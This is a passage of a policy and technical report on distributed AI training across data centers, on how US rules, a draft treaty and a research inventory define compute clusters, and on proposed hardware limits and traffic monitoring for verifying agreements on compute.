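| 24 | 16 | 33 Gbit/s |
| 24 | 4 | 8 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 16 | 1.6 Gbit/s |

Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets the sites train without waiting for one another. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can proceed with an update from just one learner, but it normally uses spare time to wait briefly for more. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, especially if they did so in fewer steps. If a learner fails, the rest continue. When it returns, it copies a recent version of the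 model from a working learner.

### What the new version costs in quality and speed

In Google's tests, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners lost almost no quality compared with ordinary data parallelism. Douillard and colleagues tested both methods on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters, and the benchmark scores were similar at every size. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary method.

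Epoch AI is less optimistic. Drawing on a 2025 study of earlier DiLoCo versions, it estimates that going from one node to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster.

The new results suggest a smaller penalty. With the ordinary method, training a 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text raised its average text score from 55.1 to 61.8. At that rate, a 1.5-fold cut in compute should lower the score by about 1.2 points. The model trained with eight learners scored 0.7 points lower than the ordinary one when both were trained on the smallest amount of text, but 0.3 points higher with ten times as much and 0.4 higher with fifty times as much. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they don't fit a constant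 1.5-fold penalty.

Model quality was lower with more learners and stronger compression. With 16 learners, the 2-billion-parameter model's average on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although its text score barely changed. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

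*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The regions had only 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data center, because the data exchanges took place during the calculations. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

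That speed advantage would not apply to a well-funded run. The researchers did not try to get more than the minimum bandwidth available, and they call the comparison "somewhat contrived" for that reason. A developer planning a large synchronized run would install enough fiber in advance. The test does show that a developer can join distant sites without that fiber, at least for a model of this size.

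In simulations with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Its reliability advantage also comes from simulations, in which 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average spent 88 percent of their time on useful work. In its post, Google compares this with 27 percent for data parallelism, but that figure is for software that cannot continue with fewer chips after a failure. Data parallelism with the kind of recovery used for Gemini 2.5 reached 58 percent. The real experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips.

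Decoupling also makes it practical to mix hardware. In a test with two generations of TPU, the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18 percent, and the researchers added a further 10 percent of random variation. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when the syncer waited for all eight learners and all of the time when it didn't, and the model scored about as well either way.

Learners can also join a run for only part of its duration. In another experiment, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 whenever extra chips were available, which cut training time by 38 percent. The sites in a run may therefore change between day and night, so a list of them made at the start would not show how much compute the run eventually used.

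### Training over the public internet

Groups without large data centers use similar methods to train over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was trained using DiLoCo, with participants exchanging updates as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 7 minutes, so communication took about 16 percent of the time. By Epoch AI's measure, the model was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a conventional developer had trained with similar compute.

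*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over commodity internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during training, and participants exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them heavily. On standard tests, the model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but it is far smaller than the largest models that companies train in their own data centers.

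These methods normally require every participant to hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the layers among participants, as in pipeline parallelism. It also compresses the data passed between them up to 100-fold, and has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports worse results from a small DiLoCo run on three supercomputers, which exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. Communication overhead was only 6 percent, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for central training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The long interval probably explains part of the gap, since Google's experiments used 24 steps, but the runs also differed in model size and hardware. The paper concludes that the method is useful for combining leftover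 computing time at several sites but does not yet compete with a central cluster.

Epoch AI expects training over the internet to keep growing quickly but not to catch up with the largest runs this decade. As of December 2025, the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralized ones. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

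Epoch AI considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips. It uses two large volunteer or commercial networks to estimate how many a project might attract:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that would allow a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fiftieth of Astra's.
- The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of about 3 × 10^27 operations, three times Astra's.

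Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that networks for training models over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The upper end assumes that AI training attracts as much investment as Bitcoin, which pays its participants. Epoch AI also thinks leading developers have little reason to use such networks, because they can afford more efficient data centers.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

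In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers need the model's new parameters (weights) after each update, but they don't need to exchange gradients with one another or with the chips that update the model.

For the trillion-parameter model, a new set of 16-bit weights is 2 terabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send at 0.8 Tbit/s. Each site needs to receive only one copy, since chips there can pass it on locally. The answers that come back are much smaller. A batch of 100 million tokens, at 4 bytes each, is 0.4 gigabytes.

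Developers can also avoid waiting for the weights to be sent. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips keep using an older model, often two to five updates behind, while the new weights arrive. This makes training less exact, so developers have to limit how far behind the model gets.

*TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the updating chips in one data center and the generating chips in another. Each step took 68 seconds, and at first every generating GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights, or 11 percent of the step. TensorHub, the software under test, sent the weights between the data centers only once, then copied them within the second. Only the first two GPUs still waited, for 2.5 seconds, and an extra copy held in reserve hid that delay.

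Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model with answers that more than 800 nodes contributed over the internet. It trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster, even though it had the software to distribute the training.

In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model, so counting only the site that did the updating would have missed about four-fifths of the run's compute. The generating chips could be anywhere with a modest connection, and they do the same kind of calculation as chips answering customers' questions. For this phase of training, a boundary based on fast links between chips captures very little of the relevant compute.

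### What spreading out still costs

Google has already trained single models across several buildings, so counting compute by building can separate chips that train the same model. Dedicated fiber costs little compared with the data centers it connects, so two linked campuses can have almost as much capacity for training one model as a single campus of their combined size.

Developers still have reasons to keep a training run at one site. According to Epoch AI, splitting a run adds points of failure, complicates scheduling and saving progress, and requires separate permits and workforces for each site. Distant sites are also limited to training methods that send little data between them, while a central cluster can run any method. A developer that had spread out its chips would be at a disadvantage if a new method needed more communication.

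Power is the main reason to accept these drawbacks. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months, and utilities are reluctant to build for one very large customer that might leave. Microsoft cites land and power as the reasons it built its second site so far from the first. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to spread a training run over several sites only when they have to, probably at scales above 10 gigawatts.

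When sites are linked by slower connections, utilization alone can overstate how much computing capacity they can combine. Chips in a DiLoCo run can stay busy nearly all the time while the model improves less per operation. If eight sites with a total of 800,000 H100-equivalents incurred the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI estimates, they would match a central cluster of only about 530,000. With the newer version of the method, the difference might be too small to measure. An estimate of linked sites' combined capacity therefore has to specify the training method as well as the bandwidth.

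## Where have laws, treaty drafts and inventories drawn the line?

The main published definitions of an AI computing cluster do not use the fast-interconnect domain. A 2023 US executive order, a proposed 2024 US rule and a draft treaty on superintelligence all group chips by location or by a connection speed that ordinary data-center networks exceed. The research group Epoch AI sets no connection requirement for its inventory. A 2022 US export rule set a threshold in the speed range of the fast links, but the government dropped that threshold a year later.

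### The executive order and the proposed rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required the owners of large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter."
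- Data-center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively."
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of such links joins them. The word matters because machines in a large cluster usually connect to switches rather than directly to each other.

The order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could perform that many in 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent utilization. At 16-bit precision, that speed requires about 101,000 H100s, roughly the size of the largest known cluster at the end of 2024.

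The order used the same definition in a section calling for regulations that would make US cloud companies report certain training runs by foreign customers. Its interim test covered a run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer who rented two linked data centers, each capable of 9 × 10^19 operations per second, could have finished a run of 10^26 operations in 16 days at 40 percent utilization, but neither data center would have met the definition. The requirement for developers to report their own models had no such gap, because it applied wherever the chips were.

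In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on any cluster they planned to acquire within six months. The proposed definition of a cluster no longer required a single data center, and it raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The notice does not explain either change, but it specifies that the maximum speed excludes sparsity and that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

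In January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was meant to carry out.

Neither text names a number format, so the number of racks needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on which precision is used. A GB300 rack performs about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 560 racks. At 8-bit precision it would need about 280. The GPU in these racks is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, so a cluster would need about 93 racks at 4-bit precision.

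The words "for training AI" might restrict the count to number formats that developers use for training. In December 2025, IFP judged that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. If the words are read that way, a cluster could later become reportable because developers changed their training methods, even with no added chips.

### The draft treaty's 16 H100s

The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is far lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, wrote the treaty, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines the "networked cluster" to which the threshold applies. Chips form one if they meet any of these conditions:

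- They are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between separate servers or enclosures adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together."

The US definitions required every condition to be met, while the treaty requires only one. The treaty therefore covers a building full of unconnected chips, as well as scattered chips that train one model over slow internet connections.

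Read literally, the definition is even broader. It sets conditions for a "networked cluster" but also covers "any set of AI chips" without conditions, so seventeen H100s in seventeen cities would count. The examples in If Anyone Builds It suggest a narrower meaning: one GB200 NVL72, three 8-GPU H100 servers in the same building, one CloudMatrix 384, a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer. Two 8-GPU H100 servers would have exactly 16 chips and fall just outside the definition.

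The drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It give several reasons for choosing 16 H100s. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model but would find a prohibited run impractical.

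The other reasons concern enforcement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold. Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce. The drafters think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They concede that clusters just above 16 chips would be hard to find, but think the treaty's governing body might still have to lower the threshold to 8.

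The two-year estimate depends on the chip and the precision. The treaty counts every operation in a training run at full value, even at 4 bits, but it measures a cluster's capacity differently. It defines one H100-equivalent as either 990 teraflops at 16-bit precision or a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,840. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 the two measures agree, since 990 × 16 = 15,840. For newer chips they can disagree:

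| Chip | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by highest TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| GB300 GPU | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin GPU | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Six GB300 GPUs would stay below the threshold if it were measured by 16-bit speed. With 4-bit arithmetic and the same 50 percent utilization, they would reach 10^24 operations in about eight and a half months. If the threshold were measured by highest TPP, only four GPUs would stay below it, and they would need about 13 months. Under either measure, newer chips make the prohibited run more practical than the drafters' example suggests. The treaty would also have to specify the measure, because a Rubin GPU's counted capacity is more than twice as high under one as under the other.

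### An inventory by campus

Epoch AI built its inventory for research, so its definition does not have to withstand evasion. The inventory counts chips "on a continuous campus without significant physical separation," which can include several buildings. It does not require a high-bandwidth network between the chips, though operators sometimes install one. Much of the data comes from news articles, papers, lists of supercomputers and rental marketplaces. These sources probably give a site's location and number of chips more often than its network layout, so a test based on how chips are connected would be hard to apply.

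For clusters built after 2024, the threshold is the speed of 1,000 H100s, or about six GB300 racks. For earlier years it was usually 1 percent of the largest known cluster at the time. The two rules gave the same threshold at the end of 2024, when the largest cluster was about 100,000 H100s. Microsoft's Atlanta site now has an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents, so 1 percent would be about 7,700. A relative threshold keeps a historical dataset to a manageable size, but in a treaty it would exempt ever larger clusters as the industry grew.

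Epoch AI specifies precision more clearly than the US texts do. It uses a chip's highest speed without sparsity at 32, 16 or 8 bits, so a cluster cannot meet the threshold on the basis of a manufacturer's 4-bit figure.

| Definition | Location | Connection | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (2023, revoked) | Single data center | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second |
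| Proposed US rule (2024) | No condition | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20 operations per second |
| Draft treaty | Same place, or one of the connection conditions | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or working together | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research inventory | Continuous campus | No condition | At least 1,000 H100s, for clusters after 2024 |

### Four systems under each definition

These definitions give different results for the same hardware. The four systems compared here are one GB300 NVL72 rack, one TPU 8t superpod, a hall with 600 GB300 racks on one network, and the same 600 racks divided equally between two buildings several kilometers apart and connected by dedicated fiber.

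The next table gives their speeds in exaflops. The US threshold of 10^20 operations per second is 100 exaflops.

| System | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 NVL72 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| One TPU 8t superpod | 14 to 30 | about 60 | 121 |
| 600 racks in one hall | 108 | 216 | about 650 |
| Each of two buildings with 300 racks | 54 | 108 | about 320 |

The definitions then give these answers:

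| System | Executive order | Proposed rule | Draft treaty | Research inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 NVL72 | No | No | Yes | No |
| One TPU 8t superpod | Only at 4 bits | Only at 4 bits | Yes | Yes |
| 600 racks in one hall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two linked buildings | Not at 16 bits; as two clusters at 8 or 4 | As one cluster, if the fiber counts | Yes | Yes, probably as two entries |

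The single rack has at most about 1 percent of the speed specified in the US definitions. It has 180 H100-equivalents, which is too few to be included in the inventory but eleven times the treaty's threshold.

At 4 bits, one superpod or 93 racks would reach the US threshold. At 8 bits, one superpod has only about 60 percent of the required speed. At 16 bits, it would take four to eight superpods or 560 racks to reach the threshold. A single pod that qualifies does so because of its size, not its fast links. If Google connected 14 pods through its Virgo network, the two US definitions would treat them as one cluster.

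All four definitions cover the hall. But if the operator left its 600 racks unconnected, the US definitions would treat them as 600 small systems and cover none of them. The treaty would still cover them, and they would still qualify for the inventory. This is a cautious way to count, because an operator could connect the racks later.

The executive order does not define "single datacenter," so it is unclear whether the two buildings count as one. Microsoft, for example, calls its three-building Wisconsin campus a data center. If each building counts separately, neither of the two in the example reaches 10^20 at 16 bits, even though their chips can train one model together. The proposed rule would have closed this gap only if a fiber link between buildings qualifies as "data center networking," which the rule does not define either.

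The treaty's result is the same however the buildings are grouped, because each has about 55,000 H100-equivalents. Grouping changes the result mainly when the threshold is close to the size of the entries, as it is for the US definitions. A low threshold avoids most disputes about large sites but covers many more small ones. It determines only which chips inspectors monitor, not how much computing power those chips can combine in one training run.

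### Which links the thresholds separate

The speeds in the three connection tests are far below those inside a fast-interconnect domain. The table converts each figure to gigabits per second in one direction.

| Link or threshold | Gbit/s, one way |
|---|---|
| NVLink, per GB300 GPU | 7,200 |
| Export rule of 2022, per chip | 2,400 |
| Scale-out network, per GB300 GPU | 800 |
| Scale-out network, per TPU 8t | 400 |
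| Proposed rule of 2024 | 300 |
| Executive order of 2023 | 100 |
| Draft treaty, total between hosts | 25 |

A threshold meant to single out NVLink domains in GB300 systems would have to be between 800 and 7,200 Gbit/s per GPU. All three cluster definitions set thresholds below that range. The scale-out networks of both Nvidia's and Google's current systems are fast enough to meet them, so each definition counts many domains as one cluster, which suits the way developers train large models.

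The US texts do not state whether their bandwidth figures apply to one cable, one chip or one machine. A server with eight GPUs, each with a 200 Gbit/s connection, has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, but no single connection exceeds the proposed rule's threshold of 300 Gbit/s. If the rule applied to single connections, a company could have stayed outside it by buying slower network cards.

The loss in speed might have been tolerable. Raffi and colleagues tested similarly slow networks and found that jobs combining data and pipeline parallelism typically scaled well, though the tests used at most about 2,000 GPUs.

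The word "transitively" creates the opposite problem, because one fast link can join two large groups. If the only connection between the two buildings in the example were a single 400 Gbit/s channel, it would provide about 19 Mbit/s for each of the 21,600 GPUs in a building, but the proposed rule could still count both buildings as one cluster.

This channel has half the bandwidth that the earlier trillion-parameter example needs if it exchanges gradients at every step, but about twelve times what it needs if it uses DiLoCo and exchanges every 24 steps. A 200 Gbit/s channel would fall below the rule's threshold but still be fast enough for DiLoCo. No single speed threshold therefore determines which buildings can train a model together.

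The treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold applies to the total bandwidth of all connections between hosts, which grows with the number of machines. Twenty-six servers with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections could exceed it. Almost any group of AI servers large enough to matter would exceed it too, and the condition about working together covers most of the rest. That condition would cover Google's DiLoCo run across four US regions, for example.

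That last condition comes closest to measuring combinable capacity, but it is also the hardest to check. If it refers to what the chips are doing now, an inspector has to know what software they are running, and an operator could start a joint run after the inspection. If it refers to what the chips could do, it might apply to any two data centers with internet access.

### The export rule that counted a chip's own links

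US export controls have used several other boundaries, including physical volume, which the rule of October 2022 made part of its definition of a supercomputer. The definition, which KPMG quotes, requires at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 at 32-bit within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic meters, or a room of 390 square meters with a three-meter ceiling. Read literally, the definition would not cover the same machines spread thinly through a much larger hall, even if they still worked on one problem.

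Another entry in the export list applies to equipment that connects computers externally at more than 80 megabytes per second, but exempts internal equipment such as backplanes, the boards that connect parts within a machine. The cables inside an NVL72 rack would arguably be exempt. A TPU pod's status is less clear because its chip-to-chip links run between racks.

The main chip control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) did apply to the fast links between chips. A chip needed a license for export to China if it could exchange at least 600 GB/s with chips other than volatile memory, counting both directions, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. A chip with 300 teraflops at 16 bits met the second condition.

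The 600 GB/s total is 300 GB/s each way when split evenly, which is exactly the NVLink bandwidth of an A100. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a manufacturer could not comply by adding a software limit that the buyer could remove. However, it applied only to individual chips and did not limit how many a buyer could connect.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with NVLink bandwidth reduced to 400 GB/s in both directions combined. This gave the H800 200 GB/s each way, compared with the H100's 450. In the earlier example of eight chips using tensor parallelism, this would cut the share of time spent calculating from 81 to 65 percent. Training would run about a fifth slower, though a developer could recover some of that speed by using less tensor parallelism or more chips.

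The government removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled ones. In a separate summary, the bureau said the revision "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter" and cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effects.

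The 2023 document is inconsistent about the transfer-rate condition. In reply to a comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it retains the condition, but the revised control described later in the document omits it. The bureau's summary supports the version without the condition.

The new control covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, regardless of how they connect to other chips. It also covers some slower chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92, and a second tier covers less dense chips.

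The density test is meant to keep buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Four chips with a TPP just below 4,800, for example, are together faster than an H100. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the concern as workarounds that take chips and "string them together." The revised rule therefore tries to control the individual chips before buyers combine them.

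This history is evidence against treating the fast links as a firm limit on training. IFP similarly argues that, for later chips that buyers can network in similar ways, the speed of each chip matters less than performance per dollar. It estimates that Chinese laboratories using Nvidia's older H200s could match the training power of US clusters built with newer Blackwell chips, which can form larger and faster domains, by spending about 50 percent more.

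The 2022 condition slowed only the connections inside a domain, so buyers could still join as many domains as they wanted over the scale-out network. Some proposals for AI chips would instead leave the fast links inside a domain alone and restrict the links that leave it.

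## Could limits on outside links turn a domain into a real boundary?

Limits on outside links could keep groups of chips from training a large model together, but only if the limits were extremely tight. The most detailed proposal would cut a group's outside connection from 400 Gbit/s to 1 Mbit/s and have inspectors watch the equipment. The group would also have to be small, because a large enough one can finish a big training run alone. Nobody has built such a system. The case for it consists of calculations, and newer chips and models have already made some of them out of date.

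If the limits held, counting compute would be much easier. In the earlier example of ten halls with unexplained computing, slow enough links would rule out a joint run, so inspectors could judge each hall separately. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a group of chips with a slow enough outside link can't usefully take part in a larger run, however inexact or incomplete the operator's declarations are.

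### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed the "fixed set", a group of AI chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything else. The owner could still run models and train small ones, but would gain little by connecting many sets to train a large one. NVLink already provides the fast links, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no chip yet enforces a limit on the links that leave the group.

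*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the fixed set with a more flexible design, the adjustable cap. In the paper, a "pod" is any group of chips that are allowed to exchange data quickly, whatever the hardware. In a fixed set, each chip is allowed to connect only to the others in its pod. The chips check for altered firmware and added chips, and stop working if they find either.

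Under an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it connects to, and refuses connections beyond a permitted number. The pod's members don't have to be named in advance. The cap can also apply to total bandwidth. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved developer or lower it again, and the chips would regularly check the current value.

Broken chips are easier to replace under a cap than in a fixed set, where O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem. But a cap needs a secure way to change the limit remotely, which is unsolved too. It would also have to count every chip that another can reach, directly or through its neighbors, because a chip in a TPU torus has direct links to only six others, even in a pod of 9,600.

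It's also unclear which component should enforce either design. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but an operator may be able to alter it easily. A single chip or switch can monitor only its own connections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and having a regulator control who receives the keys, since a chip without the right key can't read the data. The H100 can already encrypt traffic between itself and the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need similar hardware.

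### A pod of 128 chips

Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, so it works with chips companies already own, but inspectors need access to the building. They think engineers could have it ready in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly rates limits on outside infrastructure as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative.

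Their example is a pod of 128 H100s. The chips exchange data with one another at 400 Gbit/s or more, but the whole pod shares an outside connection of about 1 Mbit/s in each direction, roughly 1/500 the speed of a 5G phone. They chose 128 because Meta used that many GPUs for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pretraining, and because a group of that size can serve a large model efficiently.

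This pod would span more than one fast-interconnect domain. With H100s it would fill 16 servers, each its own domain, and with GB300s nearly two racks. The proposal creates a new boundary, which matches the edge of a domain only if an agreement sets the pod's size to one domain.

The aim is to make large training runs about 100 times slower, not impossible. A run that normally takes 100 days would take about 27 years.

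Each pod would connect to the outside through a device whose low-speed and high-speed settings an inspector can tell apart by sight. Inspectors would use cameras and random inspections to confirm the setting and the cabling. They would also monitor the supply of approved network equipment, and might require a radio-blocking enclosure around each pod. They would not need to see the operator's code, data or model weights.

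A pod needs the high-speed setting to load a model before running it. Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes and would take 75 days to load at 1 Mbit/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s the model loads in about 16 seconds, so each window could be very short.

### Why answering users needs so little bandwidth

A pod that answers users, which engineers call inference, has to receive and send only text. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A pod that trains with others by ordinary data parallelism has to exchange a gradient for each of the model's 405 billion parameters at every step. With two bytes per gradient and Meta's step time of 6.2 seconds,

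training bandwidth = 810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s each way

For inference, Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's measurement that 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. If speed grows in proportion, 128 GPUs read 40,000, and

inference bandwidth = 40,000 × 17 bits / 8 = 85 KB/s

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Because developers might switch to methods like DiLoCo, Scher and Thiergart also consider a run that exchanges updates a hundredth as often and compresses each one 100-fold. They set the limit slightly above what inference needs, which is about a hundredth of what this run would need.

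| Traffic for a pod of 128 H100s | One-way bandwidth | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 131 GB/s | about 1,000,000 |
| Gradients with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB/s | about 100 |
| Proposed limit (1 Mbit/s) | 125 KB/s | 1 |
| Reading users' text | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s | 0.14 |

Pipeline parallelism between pods sends less data than exchanging gradients, but still far too much for this link. In one of the paper's examples, a model with layers 5,000 wide could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even 100-fold compression would raise that to 1,250, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's run.

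By the same arithmetic, an earlier proposed limit was too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal, which came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to allow less than 1 GB/s of bandwidth outside an authorized pod. If that limit applied to each chip, 128 chips could together send almost the 131 GB/s that Llama's gradients require. Ordinary data-parallel training would then run at half its normal speed or faster, depending on how much of the exchange overlapped with calculation.

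The 1 Mbit/s limit, by contrast, is now too low for inference, which has become faster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a GPU of the H100's generation can generate 2,000 tokens per second, based on figures for DeepSeek's models. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would send 544 KB/s of text, more than four times the limit. A limit high enough to allow this would slow the economical training run only 24-fold, instead of 100-fold.

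The format of the answers matters even more. Chatbot services often send each token in its own package of about 200 bytes, which would bring the pod's traffic to 51 MB/s. That is about four times what the economical training run needs, so any bandwidth limit that allowed the chatbot traffic would also allow the training run. Operators would have to send bare tokens out of the pod and add the packaging outside. Compression would also help, and Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could shrink to less than one bit each.

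### Recording the traffic instead

Inspectors could also leave the outside link at full speed and record what crosses it. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that computes a hash of all data entering or leaving a data center. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspectors keep the hashes, while the data stays with the operator.

Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks whether it produces the same hash. The inspectors never see the data. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

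Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. Optical splitters copy the light in a fiber, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

The researchers have simulated the device in Python but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s. By their estimate, a data center with 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 GB/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that existing hardware can close the gap, since other engineers have built similar traffic filters for 100 Gbit/s links. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

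Storage looks affordable. In the worst case, the hashes would take up 200 petabytes a year and the operator's records 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for those records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

Recording outgoing traffic would reveal joint training between sites without slowing it down. In the earlier example of two sites training a trillion-parameter model, each site sends 100 GB/s of gradients. If a site also serves users at 40 GB/s, the gradients would more than triple its outgoing traffic. But DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers and 24 steps between exchanges needs only 1 GB/s, so inspectors would have to check the contents of the traffic as well as its volume. Checking the contents depends on repeating AI computations exactly, which is still difficult.

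The design also puts the boundary around a data center rather than a domain. The taps sit on the connection to the outside world, so they don't record traffic between racks in the building over the scale-out network. Cankaya and colleagues are working on separate taps for that traffic.

### When one pod is enough

A slow outside link doesn't stop a training run that fits inside the pod. A full TPU 8t superpod using 4-bit arithmetic could repeat Grok 4's training in about four months, so a fixed set of that size would allow one of the largest known runs.

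Even 128 chips are no longer a small number. The table gives the time a pod would need at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. The draft superintelligence treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations.

| Pod of 128 chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.5 months | 6.3 years |
| GB300 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Rubin | 8 weeks | 1.5 years |

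Lower precision would shorten these times further. An agreement could therefore limit a pod's computing speed instead of its number of chips, and lower the limit as training methods improve. But a pod still needs enough memory to hold the models it serves. Eight GB300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, just enough for a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and would take four years to perform 10^24 operations.

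Pods of eight would divide each GB300 rack into nine parts. With H100s, the proposed pod contained many domains, but a pod small enough to be safe with current chips may be only a fraction of a domain. Operators would then lose much of the benefit of the large domains they had paid for, particularly when serving mixture-of-experts models.

### Training methods that send less

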